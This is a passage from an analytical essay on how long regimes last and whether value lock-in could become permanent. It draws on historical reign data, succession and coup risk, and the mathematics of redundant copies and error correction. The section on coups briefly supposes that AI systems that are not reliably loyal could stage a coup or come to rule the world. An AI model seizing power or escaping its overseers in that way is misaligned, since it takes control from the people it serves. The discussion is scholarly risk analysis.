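Many more reigns than regimes have ended, so reigns provide more data on exit rates. Haywood, Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg examined the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE in *Here today, gone tomorrow*. The reigns ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years, so each had about a 7% chance of ending in any given year. This is surprising because an emperor's risk of natural death must have risen with age. For the overall rate to stay constant, other dangers must have declined as a reign went on, or emperors must have differed greatly in how secure they were.

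Roman emperors, by contrast, faced a risk of violent death that fell early in their reigns. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (Ramos, Costa and colleagues, 2020) covers the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, 43 of whom died violently, by murder, by suicide or in battle. For emperors exposed to that danger, the fitted rate of violent death during the first thirteen years is about 0.38/t per year, where t is the number of years reigned so far. The rate therefore falls from 38% per year after one year on the throne to 3.8% after ten.

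In these reigns, the rate falls for about the first dozen years, which looks like the start of a Lindy effect, but it jumps at about year 13 and only later starts falling again. Joseph Saleh's earlier analysis of the same emperors fits a smoother curve, in which the rate starts to rise at about year 11 and peaks at year 15. Relatively few emperors reigned that long, so the exact timing is uncertain, but both models show that a rate can fall for a decade and then climb.

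Ramos and colleagues also estimate that about a quarter of these emperors would never have died violently. When they add the Byzantine emperors, for a total of 175, the share rises to 40%. As with the patients in cure models, these emperors' rate of violent death need not have reached zero, because something else killed them first.

Emperors who inherited the throne generally ruled longer than those who gained it in other ways. The Roman record and the study of leaders that Gott cites together show that exit rates do fall in politics, at least for individual rulers over years or decades. We can learn little about regimes from the Roman record, since the empire usually continued after an emperor was murdered.

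### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of when a state or regime ends. The table gives the constant exit rate that would produce each average duration.

| What has to end | Average duration | Equivalent exit rate per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An African autocracy, with any change of polity counting as an end | 10.7 years | 9.4% | Cherif and Barley |
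| A Chinese emperor's reign | 14 years | 6.9% | Haywood |
| A full autocracy, by reaching a Polity score above zero | 84 years | 1.2% | Klimm |
| An empire | 298 years | 0.34% | Ciliberti |

The first and third rows both use Polity data on autocracies, but one average is eight times the other. Part of the difference may come from the choice of countries and period. Most of it probably comes from the definition, because an autocracy can change its institutions several times without becoming democratic.

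None of these rows records the end of a type of rule. Ciliberti's list treats each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire, and the ecologist Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says that dynasties over the past two millennia lasted no more than about 300 years. But China had emperors, with some periods of division, from 221 BCE to 1911, which counts as one exit from imperial rule in more than 2,100 years. The lifespans of states can therefore greatly overstate the exit rate for a lock-in defined by the type of rule.

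The MOROS database covers more than 440 states and has different versions for different definitions. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge describes a broad version that follows the dates historians commonly use. A stricter version counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years. The database doesn't yet separate catastrophic collapses from changes of ruling elite or government, so a warlord's coup and the disappearance of writing and cities can both appear as an ending. CSER warns users about this and advises them to run any analysis on every version.

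The start and end dates of states are also uncertain. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* calls them "rough, critical dates". Constantinople fell to Crusaders in 1204 and to the Ottomans in 1453, so the choice of end date changes the Byzantine Empire's lifespan by 249 years. The Crusaders' successors held the city until 1261, long enough to meet the 25-year standard, but a Greek government in exile at Nicaea survived and retook it. Whether the empire ended in 1204 depends on whether that government was the same state.

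Short-lived states may be missing from the record, which would make young states look safer than they were. A kingdom that lasted eight years leaves fewer inscriptions, coins and chronicles than one that lasted eight hundred. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, work out a similar effect for alien intelligences. If lifespans are exponentially distributed and the chance of detecting an intelligence is proportional to how long it lasts, the average lifespan of those we detect will be twice that of the whole population.

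Applied to states, the same assumption changes the apparent exit rate as well as the average. Suppose that all states had a constant rate of 0.67% per year, so that they lasted 150 years on average, and that a state's chance of entering the record was proportional to its lifespan. The recorded states would last 300 years on average. Their apparent exit rate at age t would be

t / (150 × (150 + t))

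The apparent exit rate is zero at the founding, 0.38% after 200 years and 0.58% after 1,000, and it approaches 0.67%. A record with this bias would show exit rates rising with age and then levelling off, much as Scheffer and colleagues found, even if no state's actual exit rate rose with age. The bias can't be this strong in Ciliberti's list, because it would make the standard deviation of lifespans only 71% of the mean, and the two are nearly equal there. A weaker bias could still explain part of the rise.

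The exit rate can also rise without missing states or steady decay. In Klimm's model, a full autocracy usually has to pass through milder scores before it counts as ended, so its exit rate starts low, rises and then levels off, even though every probability in the table stays fixed. New states may similarly start out strong, with a victorious founder and a loyal army, and be able to fall only after bad luck has weakened them. After enough good and bad periods, their starting strength no longer matters and the rate levels off.

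Pooling unlike states distorts the record in the opposite direction, because the fragile ones drop out early and the exit rate among the rest is lower. Premodern lists mix city-states with continental empires, and modern ones mix types of dictatorship that differ in durability. Since the Second World War, for example, one-party regimes have generally outlasted military juntas. If these mixed groups still show a flat or rising exit rate, then the states were less varied than they look, individual states became more fragile as they aged, or the record is missing many short-lived states.

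None of these studies of states and empires finds an exit rate falling towards zero. They differ on whether the rate is constant throughout or rises before it levels off, but in both cases the long-run rate is a few tenths of a percent per year. The result is less secure for the oldest states, because so few states last that long. In a list of 300 states with a mean lifespan of 300 years, only about eleven would reach their thousandth year, so a real decline in the exit rate that began after that age would be very hard to see.

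### No past state ruled the world

Writers who fear lock-in can accept all of this and still argue that past states are the wrong reference class (group of cases to generalise from) for the regimes they have in mind. No state in these lists governed the whole planet, and none could prevent its rulers from dying or fix the values of their successors. MacAskill thinks new technology might make the last two possible.

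The objection has some force, because outside powers clearly caused some of the historical exits. The Third Reich is one of the shortest-lived empires in Ciliberti's list, and foreign armies destroyed it. A world government would face no foreign armies. Ciliberti attributes the constant exit rate to competition, arguing that an empire's age doesn't protect it because its neighbours keep adapting too. If this explanation is right, we can't assume that the rate would also be constant for a regime without rivals.

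Size alone did not make past states last longer. *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities from 3400 BCE to 2024, includes nearly 700 large states that lasted at least fifty years. The largest, such as the British Empire, covered more than 20 million square kilometres, over an eighth of the Earth's land. Most of them lasted only a few centuries, like much smaller states. This counts against the idea that durability grows steadily with territory, but it doesn't settle how long a world government would last, because a world government would lack the rivals that even an empire ruling a quarter of the world still faces.

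Some of the danger to past states was also internal. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, a co-author of Scheffer's study, says in Washington State University's account that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, which bring down a state only if it is already vulnerable internally. A world regime could have the same internal weaknesses, but it might survive them much longer if conquest, one of the usual triggers, could no longer occur.

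If premodern states are too different from a technologically advanced world government to be evidence about its exit rate, as the reference-class objection holds, then people who make the objection can't cite Elam's two thousand years to argue that such a government would last. The exit rate would be very uncertain, and any argument for a low one would have to rest on the technologies themselves.

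The historical rate still gives a rough idea of how much danger those technologies would have to remove. At Harper's 0.35% per year, a world regime would have about a 3% chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance, it would need to remove four-fifths of the danger that past civilisations faced. If half of that danger came from foreign conquest, eliminating it by ruling the whole world would only double the regime's expected duration, from about 290 years to 570. An even chance of lasting a million years would require removing 99.98% of the danger, including nearly all of the internal danger.

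## Which causes of a regime's fall could be removed?

To remove nearly all of its danger, a regime has to deal with every serious cause of exit, because the rates from separate causes add up. In a very short time dt, a regime with a conquest rate of λ₁ and a coup rate of λ₂ has a chance λ₁dt of falling to an invader and a chance λ₂dt of falling to its own officers. The chance of both in the same instant is negligible, so with n causes the exit rate is

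λ(t) = λ₁(t) + λ₂(t) + … + λₙ(t)

It can never be lower than the rate from any one cause that remains.

A hypothetical tyranny has a 0.6% chance each year of ending through conquest, 0.7% through a coup, 0.3% through a succession, 0.3% through a popular revolt and 0.1% through any other cause. These add up to 2%, so it would last 50 years on average. The table shows what happens if it removes these causes one after another.

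| Dangers that remain | Exit rate | Mean duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2% | 50 years | 1 in 485 million |
| Coup, succession, revolt, other | 1.4% | 71 years | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Succession, revolt, other | 0.7% | 143 years | 1 in 1,100 |
| Revolt, other | 0.4% | 250 years | 1.8% |
| Other | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% |

In the last row, the regime has removed 95% of its risk of falling and lasts twenty times as long, but it is still certain to end.

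The benefit of removing a cause depends on which others remain. Ending revolts adds nine years to this regime's expected life if revolts are the first cause it removes, and 750 years if they are the last. So evidence that a cause makes little difference to today's regimes is weak evidence about its effect on a regime that has already dealt with the others.

The table's figures also hold only if removing one danger leaves the rest unchanged, which real rulers can't count on. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) think the lack of an alternative is perhaps the most important factor keeping Vladimir Putin in power, since neither the public nor the elite has anyone else to rally around. But the same lack makes an eventual transfer of power precarious. A ruler who purges capable officers may get a more loyal army but lose wars as a result. Suppose the tyranny in the table halved its coup rate to 0.35%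 by such methods, but its succession rate rose to 0.5% and its conquest rate to 0.7%. Its exit rate would fall only from 2% to 1.95%.

These effects are hard to measure from historical records. If a coup ended a regime in its fortieth year, we don't know how long the regime would have lasted otherwise. A regime too weak to control its own officers might soon have lost a war anyway.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, in what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The estimate is low partly because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and then overcome foreign rivals, internal resistance and the problem of succession all at once.

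### Foreign armies and foreign examples

Foreign armies brought down Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime just by doing better. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian societies were obviously richer and happier.

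A regime could try to shield its future leaders from such comparisons, but Caplan explains in his extracts on Econlib that a totalitarian state that cuts its elite off from freer countries falls dangerously behind them. A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to keep up with and no better-run neighbours for its officials to envy. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger.

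One of Caplan's commenters thought the absence of foreigners would also hurt a would-be despot, who needs an external enemy to justify extraordinary powers. This argument applies better to a tyranny's rise than to its fall, since an established regime may no longer need the excuse.

A more serious problem is that a world government removes the danger of conquest only while it stays united. If it breaks up, the pieces become rivals. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable. World government therefore replaces the risk of conquest with the risk of breaking up. That risk may be much smaller, but it too has to keep falling if the regime is to last forever.

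### Will competition between societies ever end?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone will easily end competition. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he disputes that immortal AI systems would let a group fix its values forever. He thinks the group would need both stable values and control of the world, and that immortality provides neither. Until recently, people thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete all the time. Nations, cities and firms also have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change greatly. He thinks MacAskill offers only one route to world control, in which a single AI rapidly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he considers this unlikely. He adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

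Karnofsky had already conceded part of this in reply to an earlier critique on Hanson's blog. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, including ageing, the turnover of generations, natural events and governments' limited ability to control what goes on. He treats competition between societies as the exception, since technologically advanced societies could still attack one another. But he gives three reasons why such competition might end. Whoever first automates scientific research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit not to encroach on one another. Settlements in space might also be much easier to defend than to attack.

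MacAskill relies on similar possibilities in his Forethought essay. He expects AI to accelerate growth so sharply that even a small lead could become decisive. Assadi accepts that this could happen, but notes that several countries might accelerate at the same time or soon after one another, so that none gets far enough ahead. Even a much richer country may not be able to conquer a poorer one. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it can aim at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

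A treaty to divide territory faces a commitment problem, because a side that becomes stronger will be tempted to break the agreement. One proposed solution is for the rivals to jointly build machines that would enforce the treaty. MacAskill thinks this could work if both sides could read an AI system's goals from its internal workings.

Assadi describes a programming contest that shows how hard such checks might be. In 2015 the contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked legitimate to expert judges but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program changed how many bytes it compared, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

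The third possibility, which scholars of international relations call defence dominance, is that defending territory comes to take much less effort and far fewer resources than conquering it. MacAskill acknowledges that past periods of defence dominance, such as those created by castles and trench warfare, ended when attackers found new methods. According to Assadi, hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands were similarly protected until farming societies had ships that could reach them. MacAskill thinks star systems might be different. If defence still has a strong advantage when nobody can invent anything new, whoever holds a star system could keep it indefinitely.

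Even with an advantage, the owner of a star system is certain to lose it eventually if attacks succeed once in a million years on average. Distance could give more protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them, so the rate of conquest from other groups would be exactly zero. But the regime would first have to survive those tens of billions of years, and it would still face rivals within its own group.

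So Hanson has a good case against assuming that competition will end, but he doesn't show that it will continue. If the aliens he describes arrive in a billion years and are strong enough to win, no regime on Earth will be strictly permanent, but one could still rule until then.

Karnofsky also argues that the long-run future might be predictable even if competition never ends. Constant military rivalry could fill the galaxy with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings, whoever the rivals were at the start. Hanson recognises that competition could settle on the "fittest" values. Such a future would be a lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define the term, even if no particular regime had a low exit rate.

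### Succession and rulers who don't age

Rush thought that every personal dictatorship must eventually face a succession crisis. "That dread day casts a long shadow before," he wrote in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*. He described a cycle in which a period of stable rule leads to a crisis, which the regime either resolves or does not survive.

Caplan considers succession the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, pointing to the milder rule of Khrushchev after Stalin and Deng after Mao. In a book-club commentary on Econlib, he suggests that later rulers tend to be milder because revolutions bring bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers to power, whereas an established regime attracts cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. But he thinks China was "amazingly lucky" to get Deng instead of another fanatic. If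 he is right about that, a milder regime becomes likely only after several successions.

A ruler who never died would avoid the risks of succession, and several rulers have tried to prolong their lives. 80,000 Hours mentions Chinese emperors who took immortality elixirs that probably contained lead, and North Korea's founder Kim Il-Sung, who received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life extension, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink.

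How much would success have mattered? Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report Caplan's view that if Stalin's own life-extension programme had worked, there would be an 80% chance that he was still ruling Russia. Their guest, Sandberg, disagreed. He had fitted a Cox model, a standard tool of survival analysis, to databases of political leaders. With age as the only personal characteristic, such a model has the form

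λ(t) = λ₀(t) × e^(β × age)

where λ₀(t) is a baseline rate that depends on time in power and β measures how strongly age affects the risk of losing it. Sandberg used his model to simulate a world in which authoritarian leaders don't age. They stayed in power for four more years on average, compared with 12 or so in reality. He explained that relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and that most fall to the powerful people around them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman still listed the published results as forthcoming in 2023.

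The two estimates imply very different exit rates. An 80% chance of lasting from 1953 to 2018 implies a rate of about 0.34% a year. If unageing dictators have a constant exit rate and last 16 years on average, that rate is about 6% a year, and fewer than 2% of them would last those 65 years.

Part of the gap exists because Stalin was not an average dictator. Sandberg found that a new dictator's risk is high at first, falls as he eliminates his competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of ageing. Stalin had killed his main rivals long before 1953, so ageing probably made up an unusually large share of his remaining risk. An average can also hide a few extreme cases. If ending ageing gave 2% of dictators another 200 years in power and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by four years.

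The small effect of ending ageing also depends on the other dangers staying as they are. If we treat all the rates as constant for simplicity, a mean reign of 12 years implies a total exit rate of 8.3% a year. A mean of 16 years without ageing implies that the other causes contribute 6.25%, which leaves about 2.1% for ageing. If surveillance removed nine-tenths of the other dangers, the mean reign would be 37 years with ageing and 160 years without it, so ending ageing would add 123 years instead of four.

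Sandberg and Caplan also measure different things. Sandberg looks at whether a ruler loses power, which can happen while the dictatorship continues, as when one general overthrows another. Caplan looks at whether the system changes, and both of his examples are rulers who died in office. The two views are compatible if ending ageing would do little to prolong the typical dictator's rule but would greatly prolong the rule of one who was already safe from his colleagues. The second kind of dictator matters more for lock-in.

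Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 in 1950 to 65, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Two of the explanations he examines are that medicine keeps dictators alive longer and that they have become better at holding on to power. Only the second would mean that the danger from rivals has fallen.

Ending ageing would lower the exit rate once, but a ruler could still lose power in other ways. An unageing ruler with a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying by accident or assassination would rule for 2,000 years on average. He could also change his mind, as people do over much shorter lives. MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences, so that a zealot could choose to be unshakeably certain of his faith. He would then be much less likely to change his mind.

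### Coups and revolts

*AGI and Lock-in* divides successful rebellions into those that the regime's essential supporters start or allow, and those that succeed even though these supporters resist. Soldiers and police can bring down a ruler by refusing to stop a crowd. If loyal AI systems replaced them, there would be nobody to refuse. These systems could also outnumber the regime's opponents so heavily that an uprising would have no chance.

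Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such a regime might not need to watch everything, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle places outside its control. 80,000 Hours adds that better lie detection could help a regime find and remove officials who aren't true believers. But it also notes that some technology, such as mobile phones, makes it easier to organise resistance.

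The main difficulty is making the AI systems loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. If the problem isn't solved before such systems are in wide use, they expect the systems to end up ruling the world. A dictator who automated his army too soon might therefore replace the risk of a coup by his generals with the risk of a coup by the AI systems. Such a coup would count as an exit from his regime, but it might not make his subjects better off.

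A regime without foreign rivals could use AI systems that were slow, expensive and thoroughly tested, because nobody else would have faster ones. Although removing one danger can let another take its place, removing foreign competition could also reduce the risk of coups, just as it would let Caplan's totalitarians isolate their elites without falling behind.

MacAskill imagines a solution in which Stalin uploads his mind to a computer and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out, in its discussion of copied brains, that human goals are partly selfish. The copies could therefore come into conflict over Stalin's position, since they would all share his ambition.

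Automation alone would reduce the danger of coups only once. To reduce it further, the regime would have to keep improving its systems or increasing its lead over its opponents.

### New generations with new values

A society can change as new generations replace old ones, even if no ruler dies and no rebel wins. This happens continuously in democracies, and Karnofsky thinks it has been a major source of change in general. He suggests that this turnover might stop if people no longer aged and had already filled all the available space, since few new people would then be born.

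MacAskill expects that most new beings will be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences. Such control could give a dictator willing subjects, but free societies might also fix their values without meaning to. Parents who pass on their values perfectly could end moral progress if it depends on young people forming their own views.

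However, how a regime changes depends on more than inherited values. In Caplan's account of how dictatorships soften, opportunists take over because the system promotes them, and this could happen even if every generation were born with the same mix of temperaments. A designer would have to control how people respond to ambition and experience, as well as what they initially want.

Small errors could also build up. Suppose each generation lasts 30 years and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to pass on its loyalty to the regime. That risk alone would limit the regime's expected life to 300,000 years. The chance of failure might shrink if each generation became better at designing the next, but a generation whose values had already shifted slightly would pass on the shifted values. To correct the shift, it would need a record of the original values and a reason to return to them.

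### Drought, dust and the death of the Sun

Natural disasters are probably among the easier causes to reduce. Droughts, floods and epidemics have helped bring down many states, but MacAskill thinks a technologically advanced society could predict and manage almost all of them. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, the few natural events that could threaten civilisation worldwide would do so mainly by raising enough dust to block the Sun for a few years. A society of machines with an energy source other than sunlight could survive that.

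In a few billion years the expanding Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, and a regime that hasn't left by then will end. Spreading across space would protect a regime from local disasters, and the protection could grow with each new settlement. But distant settlements would be harder to supervise, and some might become rivals of the kind the regime had once eliminated. The universe's usable energy will eventually run out, but that would end everything else too, so it would not count as an exit.

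### When there is nothing left to invent

New technology has often changed which values succeed. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of agriculture, which brought larger groups of people together and favoured hierarchy over equality. The printing press later helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear at technological maturity, when no major inventions would be left to make.

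New inventions differ from the other causes because they could eventually run out. Suppose there are 100 major inventions still to come, each with a 1% chance of bringing down the regime. The regime has a 37% chance of surviving them all, however long they take to arrive, and after the last one it faces no further danger from inventions. MacAskill adds that inventions would become rarer well before technological maturity, as less is left to discover. A regime that was already dominant might also be safe much earlier, because its rivals would be too weak for any single invention to make up the difference.

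A regime that didn't want to wait could try to stop technological progress. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, but its government returned to firearms after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Such a ban is therefore much safer for a world government than for a state with rivals. But a regime that freezes its technology too early may never be able to leave the Earth.

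If the world remains divided, the end of technological progress could make competition more powerful. Assadi argues that technology now changes too quickly for the institutions that compete best with a given technology to replace all the others. If technology stopped changing, they would have time to do so. Peaceful or generous societies may survive today because the traits needed to compete keep changing, and these societies might then slowly lose out.

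Technological maturity removes the danger of new inventions, but it also means that even a regime that rules everyone can no longer invent better surveillance, better weapons or more reliable ways of fixing its rulers' goals. Unless the remaining dangers are already exactly zero, the regime can keep reducing them only by making better use of what it has or by adding more of it, such as more guards, sensors and backups. If these stop helping when the exit rate is one in a billion per year, the regime will eventually fall, after a billion years on average.

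## Can copying and error correction push the exit rate to zero?

In theory, each extra backup copy makes a regime safer, whereas extra guards and sensors may eventually stop helping. If a file has a 10% chance of disappearing in any given year, two separately stored copies have a 1% chance of both disappearing in the same year, and ten copies have a one in ten billion chance of all disappearing. Each further copy cuts the risk to a tenth. Sandberg and Armstrong proposed copying as a way around the accidents that no finite protection can stop.

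### How many copies does it take to last for ever?

Suppose each copy has a chance μ of failing in any period, failures are independent, and the owner replaces every lost copy before the next period. The chance that all N copies fail in the same period is μ^N. If N is fixed, this chance is the same in every period, so the data are certain to be lost eventually. With μ = 0.1 and periods of a year, data kept in five copies last 100,000 years on average.

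The number of copies therefore has to grow. If there are N(t) copies in period t, the chance of surviving every period is

P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

As with any series of separate dangers, P is above zero only if the yearly chances of losing every copy, μ^N(t), have a finite sum. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) had already shown that adding one copy a year is enough, because μ + μ² + μ³ + … is finite. Even if each copy has a 50% chance of failing each year, the data then have a 29% chance of lasting forever.

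Sandberg and Armstrong prove that much slower growth will do. Their theorem says that the data have a positive chance of lasting for ever if the number of copies grows as log_a(t), where the base a is greater than 1 and less than 1/μ. The proof rewrites the chance of losing everything in period t as a power of t:

μ^(log_a t) = t^(log_a μ) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/μ) / ln a

The sum of t^(−b) over all periods is finite exactly when b is greater than 1, which requires a to be less than 1/μ. The formula gives fractions of a copy, and no copies in the first period, but rounding and adding a few copies don't affect whether the sum is finite.

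The base a is the factor by which the archive's age grows before the owner adds another copy. With μ = 0.1, the owner must add copies more often than once per tenfold increase in age. The table compares four owners. The first always has five copies, and the others start with one in year 1.

| When the owner adds a copy | Copies in year one billion | Lasts a million years | Lasts a billion years | Lasts for ever |
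|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (always five) | 5 | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| When the age has grown tenfold | 10 | 0.4% | 0.03% | 0 |
| When the age has grown fivefold | 13 | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| When the age has doubled | 30 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

In the second row, each stretch of time has ten times as many years as the one before and a tenth of the yearly risk, so every stretch is equally dangerous. In the last row, each stretch has twice as many years and a tenth of the yearly risk, so it is only a fifth as dangerous as the one before. Nearly all of that owner's 12% chance of failure comes in the first three years. An owner who started with five copies and added one at each doubling would have about one chance in 80,000 of ever losing the data, and would need only 34 copies in year one billion.

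Fewer copies are needed if each one becomes safer over time. If the chance of losing each copy in a given period falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, a single copy is still certain to be lost eventually. Sandberg and Armstrong note that adding a second copy gives a chance of lasting for ever, because the chance of losing both in the same period falls as 1/t².

The theorem removes one of the sceptic's reasons for believing in a minimum exit rate. Random accidents, including quantum ones, can't impose a minimum if they affect each copy independently and the number of copies keeps growing.

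### Five copies for a billion years

A merely very long life takes only a few copies. A calculation by Finnveden, to which *AGI and Lock-in* links, considers a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) with five copies in different parts of the world. Each copy has a 0.1% chance of destruction on any day, or about once every three years, and its keepers notice the loss and replace it within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. There are about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days in a billion years, so the chance of keeping the data for that long is

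exp(−3.65 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 99.96%

With four copies it would be 69%, and with three it would be practically zero. How often the keepers check and replace copies matters as much as the number of copies. If they did this only once a month, the expected life of the set of five would drop from 2.7 trillion years to less than four million.

Individual bits can also flip inside a copy that otherwise survives. Finnveden assumes the error rate of ordinary computer memory, at which an unprotected bit has only a 0.4% chance of staying correct for a billion years. If the computer stores every bit three times and resets all three to the majority value each day, the petabyte will still pick up about two million errors over that time. If it stores every bit five times, there is a 99.99% chance of no errors. Five such copies in five places would need 25 petabytes. A society with rivals might not be able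 to spare that much storage for all its data, but it would need this protection only for the few files that define its goals.

### Correcting errors with faulty parts

Storing everything five times is a crude method. Claude Shannon proved in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that a sender can make errors as rare as desired without repeating a message ever more often. Every noisy channel has a capacity, and a suitable code can achieve this at any rate below it. In his example, a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips 1% of them at random. Its capacity is 919 bits a second, so the sender needs only about 9% more digits than on a perfect channel. However, the code has to work on long blocks of data.

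Shannon's result is about sending messages, but the keepers of a permanent archive have to read and rewrite the same data forever. If the code has a fixed length, each rewrite has the same tiny chance of error, so one will eventually fail. A permanent archive therefore needs protection that grows with time.

The machinery that corrects errors also makes them. The computer scientist Gács (1986) notes that any information a computer stores while working is subject to decay, so something must actively maintain it. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, analysed a device that takes three versions of a signal and passes on the majority value. If each incoming version has an independent chance η of being wrong, and the device itself has a chance ε of malfunctioning, the output is wrong with probability

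η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three inputs are wrong. If ε is below 1/6, repeated use of such devices holds the error at a stable level, which is about 1.03% for ε = 1%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error climbs towards 50% and the signal becomes worthless, so this kind of redundancy works only if the parts are already fairly reliable.

Above that standard, computing follows the same pattern as copying, in which each small addition of redundancy divides the risk of error by a large factor. Von Neumann replaced each wire in a machine with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from parts that fail 0.5% of the time. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need about 14,000 wires in each bundle. A quarter more wires would make it 1,600 times as reliable. He guessed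 that the bundles in a simple memory need to grow only with the logarithm of how long the memory must last. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, credit Dobrushin and Ortyukov with a rigorous proof that the redundancy reliable circuits need grows in a similar way.

A memory can correct its errors without a common clock. Chakraborty and Lee (2026), in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*, study grids in which each cell updates at random times and responds only to nearby cells. They prove that an infinite grid with suitable rules can store a bit indefinitely if the noise is weak enough. A finite grid eventually loses the bit, but simulations suggest that the time this takes grows exponentially with the grid's width. Some rules that preserve a memory when all the cells update together fail when the cells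 update at random times.

### From stored data to a lasting institution

A perfectly preserved record of an institution's goal has no effect unless someone or something acts on it. In Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's account, AI systems hold the goal and act on it. They point out that writing preserves only a little of what its authors thought. For example, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about moral dilemmas that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had learned the founders' wishes in detail. The institution could compare its working systems with stored originals and restore any whose goals had changed. It could also store, in many places, everything it needed to rebuild itself, so that no local accident could destroy it.

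Such an institution has copies, but the theorem applies to it only if the survival of any one copy counts as the survival of the whole. Eubanks points out this condition, which holds for data but not for an original oil painting. A regime falls somewhere between the two. A perfect copy of the Soviet constitution in a vault would not have kept the Communist Party in power in 1991. A regime's surviving copy must be able to restore the rest of the system to power, which may be impossible once somebody else has taken over.

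### One event that destroys every copy

The theorem's most fragile assumption is that the copies fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event that destroys all the copies together, or all the safeguards. If such an event has a constant yearly chance c, the total chance of losing everything in a year is roughly

c + μ^N

More copies shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the exit rate can't fall below c. Suppose an event that would destroy all five of Finnveden's copies has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. The expected life of the data then drops from 2.7 trillion years to one million, and a sixth copy adds practically nothing to that.

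Sandberg and Armstrong expect common causes of failure to dominate in reality, and they say that beyond a certain point, making more copies doesn't help. Eubanks likewise concludes that a plan to last forever must eliminate every constant chance of universal destruction, such as a giant comet hitting the planet that holds all the copies.

Weaker connections between the copies do much less harm. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population in which a fraction of the copies always share the same fate, while the rest fail independently. If half share a fate, the owner needs about twice as many copies for the same protection. Even if the owner needed the square of the original number, the number required would still grow very slowly. Correlation therefore only slows the fall in the exit rate, as long as enough copies could still drive the joint risk to zero. But adding copies may raise the risk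 if a large collection attracts terrorists.

Experience with ordinary data storage suggests that it is hard to prevent a single cause from damaging many copies. *Bit Preservation* (Rosenthal, 2008) reports a study of more than 1.5 million disk drives over 41 months that found over 400,000 cases of silent corruption, in which stored data changed without any recorded error. More than 30,000 of these were discovered only when the system was trying to rebuild data after a failure. Another study found that every current method of combining disks for protection had flaws that could lose data. Identical systems are especially vulnerable because one software bug can damage the same data in all of them. Human error and sabotage by insiders also cause losses, and backups offer little protection against someone with access to all of them.

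These figures describe commercial equipment from nearly two decades ago, and a regime that cared about permanence could do much better. It could use different hardware and software at each site, and several independent systems to detect and replace lost copies. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest that the number of these repair systems should also grow with the logarithm of time, and that further systems should replace faulty ones. This protects against accidental failures in the repair systems, but not against a design error they all share.

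Keeping copies far apart also helps. A meteor can destroy every copy in one building, but events that could destroy copies on several planets are much rarer, and events that could reach several star systems are rarer still. Distance also slows repair, however. If two sites are ten light years apart, news of a loss takes ten years to arrive and a replacement takes at least another ten, so the relevant μ is the chance of losing a copy over twenty years or more. Extra copies can make up for this delay, so distance makes the exit rate fall more slowly as copies are added but doesn't set a minimum for it.

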